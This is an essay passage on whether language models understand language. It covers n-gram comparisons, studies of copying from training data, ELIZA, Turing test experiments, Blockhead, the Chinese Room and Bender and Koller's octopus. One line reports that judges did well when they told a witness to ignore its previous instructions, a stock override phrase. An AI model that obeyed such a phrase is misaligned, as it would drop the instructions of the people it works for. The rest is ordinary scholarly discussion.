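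Language models are therefore Markov chains, but very little follows from this, because the proof makes no assumptions about what is inside the network. It applies equally to a program that stores 14 rows of numbers and to one that works them out by an ingenious method, as long as both give the same probabilities. Similarly, a printed table of EQUATION's answers would match the program, although only the program calculates anything. A chatbot that can search the web or consult saved notes is also a Markov chain if the state includes the web pages and the notes.

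Millière and Buckner warn against a similar mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so people conclude that this is all it does and that it therefore can't reason. Millière and Buckner reply that later training optimises models for other things, and that the goal of a training procedure doesn't fully describe what the procedure produces. The charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" also depends on a claim about whether a system can get meaning from text alone.

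The important difference is how each program arrives at its probabilities. An n-gram model keeps a separate row of probabilities for each context, so even a thousand occurrences of "the cat saw the bird" in its source text don't affect its predictions after "the kitten saw the". A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for every context, so training on a sentence about a cat can also change what it predicts about a kitten.

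The size of GPT-3's table shows that the network must do something of this kind. Its training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so almost none of the possible contexts occurred in it, yet the network produces probabilities for every one. It takes experiments to show whether these probabilities are any good, and whether the network does anything more sophisticated than a well-designed system of backing off.

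### How much do language models copy?

Language models might mostly stitch together passages from their training text. Researchers can test this by checking whether the strings in a model's output also occur in the training text, then doing the same check on new writing by people and comparing the results.

The 2021 study *How much do language models copy from their training data?* measured copying by the small models of its day. In the output of models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of word pairs were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in human text. For triples, the figures were 17% to 22% and 31%. For strings of more than six words, however, the models' output was more novel than the human text.

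Merrill and colleagues repeated the exercise with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-weight model trained on the Pile, and found nearly the opposite pattern.

| Length of string | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the larger model and training set, and they found that bigger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones. The result also depends on which human text is used for comparison. When they first used documents held back from the Pile, as the earlier study had done with its own data, Pythia's writing looked more original than people's. But a quarter of those documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the training text, so the researchers switched to newer documents.

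Many of the longer copied passages were standard lines of code or software licences, which programmers would copy too. One 64-token stretch of a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The model also copied more when the researchers made it favour likely tokens more strongly, with the share of new ten-token strings falling from 93% to about 70%. With one method that searches for the most probable text overall, the model produced a document containing 408 consecutive tokens from its training data.

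Language models recite training text, sometimes at length, but under ordinary settings most of the ten-token sequences they write do not appear in it. This rules out the idea that they only retrieve stored text, as Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, does. But novelty is weak evidence of understanding, since the Markov-chain program Mark V. Shaney also produced a new sentence when it wrote about spending an evening with a grain of salt. Exact matching also counts a close paraphrase as original. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore compares by meaning, matching passages of 50 to 500 tokens with the most similar passages in the training text, so that a paraphrase counts as a near copy.

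### Do their predictions come down to counts?

A model might write new sentences and still choose each token in much the way an n-gram model would. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far this goes. He trained a transformer with 160 million weights on simple children's stories and compared its predictions on new stories with those of 378 counting rules. Each rule uses up to seven of the preceding tokens, and may keep a token, ignore it or let any other token stand in its place. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, the rule that came closest to the model kept "loved to" and accepted any name before it. Both it and the model predicted "play". (The story had "climb".)

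For 78% of tokens, the closest rule had the same first choice as the model. But Nguyen selected the rule separately for each token, after seeing the model's prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, he could find a close match even if no single rule predicted the model well. When he used one fixed rule throughout, backing off from seven tokens, the agreement was 56.7%. Extending that rule from five tokens to seven added only about two percentage points.

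Nguyen says the rules describe the model's predictions but don't explain them, because his method gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit. He also thinks it obvious that the best models go well beyond such rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request. Still, 56.7% is substantial for one simple rule, and on easy text a small transformer and a counting program often make the same prediction.

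Counting also seems to be a stage that models pass through. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with up to 12 billion weights. They tried to reproduce each model's probabilities from three simple quantities: how common a word is, how likely it is given the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it. Early in training, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but never dropped below half.

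As training went on, the models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, and then counts of longer strings. The largest models were already improving on standard tests while these simple statistics explained less and less of their predictions. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had begun to respond to more complex patterns.

The remaining half is hard to interpret. Common words are more likely to come next, so any good predictor of English will agree with the counts much of the time, whatever its method. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) studied how long readers' eyes rest on each word. The models whose predictions were closest to n-gram statistics matched these times best, and today's best transformers did worse because they had learned more complex statistics. Readers understand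 what they read even though their reading speed follows simple counts, so a resemblance to n-gram statistics is weak evidence that a system understands nothing.

Tests where counting and other methods should give different results are more informative, and one such test is to vary the length of the context. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares transformers with an improved, hierarchical n-gram model that has the same number of adjustable weights and the same amount of training. The n-gram model predicts better when the context is short, but the deeper transformers overtake it as the context gets longer.

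Grammar provides another. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model could rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. The two sentences about the cat and the bird are a small example of the same problem. Psycholinguists now test models on openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are". A program that relied on the last two words would favour "is", because "the cabinet" is singular. Millière and Buckner report that modern language models are generally sensitive to the real subject in such sentences.

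A model trained on much of the internet might have seen enough similar sentences to choose the right verb form by some shortcut. Researchers have therefore also trained models only on text in which the verb comes directly after its subject. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment of this kind in which the models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated the two. An n-gram model trained on the same text would have had no counts for such sentences, and backing off to shorter sequences would have led it to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. To get the verb right, the network has to keep track of which noun is the subject, although it could do that without knowing what keys are for.

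## Does convincing people show that a program understands?

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a computer program. She asked to talk to it herself, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum told the story in 1967 to show how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding, but by 1976 he found such reactions alarming. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have tried to identify the secretary, quote him as saying that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

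The anecdote is weaker evidence than Weizenbaum thought. He didn't report what the secretary typed or what she believed the program was doing. She may have felt understood, but she may also have wanted privacy, as she would if her employer watched her write in a diary. Later writers often confuse her with the young woman in the published conversation about her boyfriend. Berry and Ciston's team discussed whether the women were fictional or composites, but said in August 2024 that they were almost certain of the secretary's name.

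Weizenbaum reported in his 1966 paper that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies are fluent is now called the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols put together by a computer.

To apply that definition, we have to know how much understanding is warranted, which is harder to judge for a language model than for ELIZA. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and commentators attributed this to the ELIZA effect. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) notes that Lemoine had asked LaMDA about ELIZA, and that LaMDA replied that ELIZA was just a collection of keywords, whereas LaMDA used language "with understanding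 and intelligence". The commentators had good reason to distrust that reply, but calling Lemoine's belief an ELIZA effect assumes that he was wrong without showing it.

### Why people make sense of replies that have none

Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users were only giving it the credit people give each other in every conversation. A puzzling reply can even improve people's opinion of the speaker, because they think of a subtler interpretation to explain it. ELIZA benefits from this when it brings up the boyfriend again after the word "Bullies." People decide that the speaker is less smart than they thought only when their excuses for the speaker become too many or contradict each other.

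The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had a similar explanation but did not think users were deluded. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, he had spent two decades on experiments in which people asked questions and received a random yes or no. The participants were often more satisfied with the random answers. Garfinkel argued that people in conversation treat each other as competent until proven otherwise and let small oddities pass. ELIZA's users had to work harder because the program did not do its share, and he thought this effort made the conversation more satisfying.

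Garfinkel worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968 alongside Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, the psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital who used the YAPYAP script. In an exchange from one of their papers, a person says that their feelings of depression usually start when they go to work, and the program replies with a request to elaborate a little. The program could have given the same reply to almost any statement. The researchers complained that disputes about the computer's intelligence distracted people from what they could learn from the program about communication. Garfinkel's archive holds printouts of their subjects' sessions, which are the only known conversations between the original ELIZA and members of the public, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*.

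Garfinkel designed scripts for ELIZA and a related program, LYRIC, that he could disrupt. He wanted the conversations to fail because the point at which people gave up would show what they had contributed up to then.

If Weizenbaum and Garfinkel are right, feeling understood is poor evidence that a program understands. The feeling may still be correct, since people make the same allowances for friends and colleagues, who usually do understand them.

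### Measuring success by the number of people fooled

In 1962, before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum published a short article called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played gomoku, a board game similar to Go. As Shrager recounts, he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. One could measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

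By this measure, a program that fools 60% of people for five minutes does as well as one that fools 20% for fifteen. Both results measure how people respond to the program, not how it works.

Weizenbaum also repeated an observation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that people tend to call behaviour intelligent until they can see what produces it, and then call it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum meant this as a criticism of AI, but it is also a reason to be careful about dismissing programs. If explaining how something works showed that it lacked intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people lack it too. ELIZA's rules are evidence against its understanding because they contain nothing about boyfriends or bullies, which would be true even if nobody had read them.

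### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In what is now the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

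Turing described several variants of his imitation game, including one in which a man pretends to be a woman. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) takes this as a sign that he meant the game to illustrate an argument, not to serve as a practical exam.

Many people have run Turing's test as an exam anyway, but they have not agreed on the pass mark. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast and not part of the test, but some later writers treated a program as having passed if it fooled 30% of judges. Judges who are right 70% of the time can tell the program from a person, so a better standard is 50%, which is what they would get by guessing.

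Some tests use a simpler, two-party design in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. A judge in these tests can call every partner human, whereas a judge who talks to both a person and a program has to choose between them.

Two early successes depended heavily on the character the program played. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, wrote PARRY to simulate a patient with paranoia. The program tracked levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which changed with what the interviewer typed and affected its replies. In the early 1970s Colby's team had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teletype. Other psychiatrists then read the transcripts and identified the program only about half the time.

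These judges were experts, but the program was imitating a patient with paranoia, which made their task harder. Such a patient may dodge questions or suddenly return to a grievance, so the judges could not take an evasive reply as a sign of a machine. At the extreme, a program that imitated a patient who refused to speak could pass without writing anything.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The organisers, who used a pass mark of 30%, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge.

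### ELIZA against modern language models

If judges can't tell a program from a person, the program may be very good or the judges may be careless. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen include ELIZA in their Turing tests to tell which, because judges who reliably spot ELIZA are not just guessing.

ELIZA initially did surprisingly well, beating GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and some versions of its successor GPT-4 that had different instructions (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). It lacked the wordy helpfulness that people associate with chatbots, and it said too little to get facts wrong. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reported the next experiment, which also used the two-party design. Judges took GPT-4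 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, and they identified real people as human more often than either.

Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran the harder three-party test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform, who took turns as judge and as human witness. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should try to seem human. They also gave some models a "persona" prompt, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later experiment with 205 people extended the conversations to fifteen minutes.

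| Program | Persona prompt? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the actual person almost three times out of four. Even the students, who could ask about campus life, chose it over their fellow students 69% of the time. Tripling the length of the conversation helped judges identify ELIZA but not the language models with personas. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others.

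These results show that language models can pass a Turing test, even against judges who can recognise a weak program. But the table also shows why the pass rate is a bad measure of understanding. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a model that can summarise a contract or find an error in a computer program. And GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received the persona prompt, though its weights stayed the same. Being told to use slang did not double whatever it understood about subjects such as dating or San Francisco.

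### What the judges paid attention to

Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games, about things like the witness's day or job, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons judges gave for their choices concerned linguistic style, such as typos, and how smoothly the conversation went. Several who chose ELIZA as the human said that it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

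Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Language models are trained on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they may be able to easily imitate a person's answers about these experiences.

Judges were also often right when they took a witness's not knowing something as a sign that it was human. Judges would therefore recognize a model that answered every question well. In UC San Diego's article about the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

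A program can beat real people at seeming human partly because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of how people write better than most of its human opponents did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to pass, a program has to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. If ELIZA answered a question about someone's job with I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY, adding a typo would not make it a good answer. I think this is right about ELIZA, but a direct test would be better, and they did not include a version of ELIZA that used slang.

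### Other judges, other results

In May 2026 a Finnish experiment tested whether the result would hold in a language with much less training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail. Finnish people write quite differently in formal and casual settings, and earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had difficulty passing as majority Finns. (The same finding shows that failing an imitation game says little about whether someone understands a language.)

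Each judge sent written questions to a person and the model and saw both answers together. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen describe one who asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, then decided based on a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better.

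With only 36 judges, the result is compatible with anything from clearly worse than guessing to being right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment also had no weak program such as ELIZA for comparison, and the model had instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a useful clue. Bergen had said after the American experiments that models could appear human but might not be able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment adds to those because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions from the description of the game that the human players received.

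Results vary a good deal with the judges and the kind of conversation. According to *Who are you?*, people facing a bot identified it 60% of the time in an online game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and its judges were right about 73% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions about experience were a poor strategy for most of Jones and Bergen's judges, but climbers presumably did better with them because they knew what a good answer sounds like.

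A program can be a better judge than most people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments and asked which one had a human witness. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time. Across all the programs tested, the people who held the five-minute conversations were right in about 53% of games. The comparison is rough because the benchmark uses a filtered selection of games. Still, it suggests that many human judges missed signs of a machine in the transcripts, so whether a program can be told apart from a human depends on who is judging.

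### Blockhead

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that fooling every judge, however expert, would not show that a program was intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which its replies make sense. Programmers have written all of these conversations in advance. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line.

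Philosophers call this machine Blockhead. It would pass any one-hour Turing test, but it only searches a look-up table, and Block concluded that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. Dr Decode, who preferred EQUATION to LOOK-UP, would agree. Someone who thinks that understanding is a matter of what a system can do could say that Blockhead lacks the relevant ability, because it cannot reply once the hour is over, or could accept that it understands for an hour.

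The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. In Jones and Bergen's longer experiment, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. If the judge chose each from only a million possibilities, the table would need a reply to each of

(10⁶)¹¹ = 10⁶⁶

sequences of messages. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

Block's argument still stands, because he was attacking the idea that being intelligent just means being able to pass such a test. An imaginary machine that passes without intelligence is enough to refute that definition. But the size of the table matters if passing is only supposed to be evidence of intelligence, because judges only meet machines that can exist, and none of those could hold a table this large. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). A machine that can keep up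 a sensible conversation for long enough, whatever the judge says, must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

The argument about size rules out a stored table of replies, but a program without one may still use only simple, shallow rules. ELIZA's rule for "why can't I", for example, works for every possible ending of the sentence, so one line replaces an enormous number of table entries.

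Language models are not literally Blockheads, because they are too small to store the table of replies that a Blockhead uses. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. Even if each weight could store a complete reply, the model would hold fewer than one in 10⁵⁴ of the replies that the table needs. Millière and Buckner add that researchers have found limits on how much text these models can memorise.

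Millière and Buckner also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts all this but thinks that language models mostly succeed by filling in between similar examples they have seen, and do badly on questions unlike any of them. Most Turing tests so far are poorly suited to checking this, because the judges mostly make small talk, which is very common on the internet.

### What a pass is evidence of

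Passing a Turing test directly supports a claim about particular judges and conversations. With the right instructions, GPT-4.5 can chat for five minutes with American students and online volunteers who can't tell that it is a machine. This is useful for estimating, for example, how easily a scammer could use it to impersonate someone.

Whether convincing the judges is also evidence that the program understands depends on what else could explain the result. ELIZA's low score makes it unlikely that the judges were careless, and the language models can't be looking up replies in a table of stored conversations, because the table would be impossibly large. The result is therefore evidence that they can respond appropriately to a wide range of messages that nobody prepared them for. ELIZA can't do this, as people found when they stepped out of the patient's role. On an ability-based account,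 this ability is part of understanding everyday English, while on a model-based account it is a reason to look inside the program and find out how it produces its replies.

The tests are much weaker evidence that a program understands any particular subject. A witness who says that work was boring and that it might rain later has shown very little understanding of work or weather. A better test of whether a program understands climbing would be to have an experienced climber ask it about a route nobody has written about, and judge whether its answers would get someone safely to the top rather than whether they sound human.

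## Can a system trained only on text understand anything at all?

A climber might question a language model about a new route and find every answer sound. Several philosophers and linguists would still deny that the model understood climbing, because they think understanding requires something that a program, or a system trained only on text, can't have. They disagree about what that is. Some of their arguments, if they work, show that a language model understands nothing. Others only set a requirement that a system might partly meet.

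### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

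The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this conclusion by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more sheets, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that one sheet contains a story about a hamburger, that another contains questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes back answer them.

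Searle wrote that his Chinese room argument would also apply to ELIZA. This case is easy to imagine because anyone can work through ELIZA's DOCTOR script by hand. With a Chinese translation of the script, a person who knew no Chinese could reply to a patient for an hour without learning what the patient's problem was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a survey of the debate, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

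1. If running some program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle concluded only that the right program would not be sufficient for understanding. He thought that brains are machines and that a machine made of other materials might also understand, provided it had the same causal powers as a brain.

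Critics most often reply that the man is just one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although the man doesn't, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

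That answer works only if Searle must share any understanding that goes on inside his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reasons to doubt that he must. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which most of us couldn't solve ourselves. David Cole imagines people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies wouldn't give Searle's height or say what he ate. If anyone in the room understands those questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that no one does.

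Cole's point weakens the argument but doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. A character in a novel also has a height and eats breakfast, but nobody infers from this that the book contains a second mind.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, with a camera to see and arms to hammer nails. Searle noted that this concedes his main point, because it adds a connection with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He also thought the connection didn't help. Suppose some of the symbols entering the room come from the robot's camera, and some of those leaving it move the robot's legs. The man still only matches shapes, and doesn't know that he is steering a robot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a camera and a mind, not that every link would be wrong.

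Searle later generalised the argument, claiming that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that formal operations alone are not enough for contents. David Chalmers answered with a parody in which recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and nothing formal is enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a cake. He meant that a running program, like a baked cake, is a physical thing with effects of its own.

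But Searle could say that the crumbliness comes from the butter and flour, which is very close to his view of brains. The underlying disagreement is about whether understanding depends on what a thing is made of, as crumbliness does, or is more like addition, which a brass machine and a silicon chip can both really do. The story of the room makes understanding seem like crumbliness, but it gives no independent reason to think so.

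### Does a language model's map of meanings change the argument?

Nonzero's essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have refuted Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle wrote that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", but a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position on a map. The essay gives a simplified map that plots animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with related meanings tend to be close together. "Apple" is closer to "banana" than to "Appalachia", even though its spelling is more like that of "Appalachia". According to Nonzero, the rules in Searle's room include no such map.

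This does not refute Searle as easily as the essay suggests. Schank's programs also contained organised information about restaurants, as Searle knew. He claimed that no formal procedure would be enough for understanding, whatever it contained. Someone could give the man in the room the weights of a language model and tell him to multiply and add. With LLaMa-3.1-405B, at one multiplication per second, he would need about 13,000 years to produce each token, and he would still know no Chinese.

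The map makes a bigger difference to the systems reply. Searle mocked the idea that part of him understood Chinese by saying that this part knew only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is a fair description of a table of replies, but a poor one of a system that places "apple" near "banana" and uses the relationship to answer new questions.

Searle also argued that when computers seem to mean things, the meaning is in the minds of their programmers and users. That explanation is convincing for ELIZA, since Weizenbaum wrote the rule about "everybody". But nobody wrote the map in a language model, and it came out of training instead, although the training text came from people who knew what they meant by it.

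Several critics think people's reactions to the room are unreliable because it is so slow, here taking 13,000 years. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to see. The comparison shows that failing to notice understanding in a slow room is weak evidence that there is none, though it doesn't show that a fast enough room would understand.

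Even if the argument is sound, it does not support the binary view. Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood stories in English, those in French less well, those in German even less, and those in Chinese not at all. He also said that cars and adding machines are "not in that line of business", and that a computer's understanding "is zero". He therefore accepted degrees among systems that understand at all, but drew a sharp line between those systems and everything else. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, however, argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say, in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, which we can use to make predictions without knowing why its equations are as they are.

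### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave an argument aimed at language models in particular. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the surface taps the cable and learns to predict what each of them will write, well enough to imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. The octopus has never encountered a catapult or anything one might build it from. According to Bender and Koller, it can't know what the message means, and its replies will eventually show this.

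The argument relies on two definitions. *Climbing towards NLU* takes meaning to be the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, and it takes a language model to be any system trained only to predict strings of text. The reasoning is then:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside it, namely what speakers intend.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
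3. A system can't learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning.

The third premise is the weakest. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that scientists use patterns they observe to form theories about the unobservable microscopic things that produce them. A clever enough octopus could likewise ask what kind of world would produce the messages on the cable. If the islanders write about coconuts falling, rolling and hitting people on the head, the octopus might work out that coconuts are heavy and round. Goldstein and Levinstein think it unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult, since that depends on what goes on inside the octopus.

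Scientists do start with an advantage, because they compare unseen things with things they have seen. The octopus has this advantage too, since it lives among rocks and can pick them up. A language model trained only on text has no such experience, so the octopus is in one respect better placed to understand language than the model it represents.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Language models now routinely write working software to specifications that nobody has written before, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that prediction. But developers train most of today's models on more than predicting text, so these models fall outside the definition and their success doesn't directly test what Bender and Koller claimed.

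The argument also does not show that the octopus understands nothing. Some of what the islanders write is about the messages themselves, such as "please repeat that" or "you didn't answer my question". The octopus has direct contact with messages, repetitions and unanswered questions, because they all pass along the cable. The same is true of a language model and the words "comma" and "sonnet", because its training text contains commas and sonnets as well as remarks about them. Bender and Koller require contact with what words are about, and a system trained only on text could meet that requirement for some words but not others.

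### Meaning from other words

One can also reject the first premise, that meaning is a relation to something outside language. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of related concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to justice and no perpetual motion machine exists. What people know about such a machine is all available in text: it would run forever without fuel, this would break the laws of physics, and an inventor who offers to sell one is mistaken or dishonest.

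The computer scientist Christopher Manning uses the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, and would have a richer idea after hearing one played. Someone who has only been told that it resembles an oboe also has some idea. Manning concludes that language models learn meanings, because they learn enormous numbers of such connections between words.

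Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, quotes this passage and rejects its conclusion. The description helps a person because that person already understands "oboe", "Indian" and "music". Someone who knew how all these words relate to one another, but not what any of them meant, would learn nothing from the description. Durt adds that babies understand a good deal about the people and situations around them before they learn any words, and that they attach words to this understanding.

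Durt is right that the example doesn't fully support Manning's conclusion, since it starts with a person who already has a language. But that doesn't show that a complete network of relations is worthless. Millière and Buckner summarise philosophers' other worries about conceptual roles. If a word's meaning depends on its connections with every other word, then changing your mind about oboes slightly changes the meaning of every word. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also included links with what a thinker perceives and does, and a text-only model has neither in any obvious sense.

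Both sides of this dispute accept that learning a word's meaning is not "a matter of all or nothing", which favours the degree view. Durt agrees that most people understand "shehnai" only partly, but says that language models don't understand meaning at all, though their knowledge of surrounding text can go remarkably far in making up for what they lack. On this view, models have a substitute for understanding that comes in degrees.

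### Meaning from other people

Another reply to Bender and Koller is that language models don't have to connect words with the world, because people have already done it. Someone who knows only that Feynman was some physicist or other can still ask when Feynman died, and the question is about Feynman. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by a chain of use. People gave a baby a name, and others learned it from them and passed it on. Later speakers can use the name to refer to the man even if they know little about him or believe falsehoods about him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this explanation to language models. If a model belongs to the right linguistic community, its words can refer to what that community's words refer to.

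On Kripke's account, though, a speaker must intend to use the name as the person they learned it from did, and a language model may have no intentions. Some philosophers therefore weaken the requirement. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that even mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to a technology for copying text, whose output means something because the source did. They also raise a problem for this comparison. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, invent a name for one part of it, and keep using that name, even though it can't have inherited the reference from anyone.

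Even if inherited reference works, it answers only the objection that a model's text is meaningless, not the objection that the model doesn't understand the text. When ELIZA asked a user about the boyfriend who had made her come there, the question was about her actual boyfriend, because she had supplied the words. If copying is enough for reference, ELIZA's output referred to him, even though ELIZA understood nothing about him. Goldstein and Levinstein describe someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whether those sentences mean something is a separate question from what the reader has in mind.

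### Stochastic parrots

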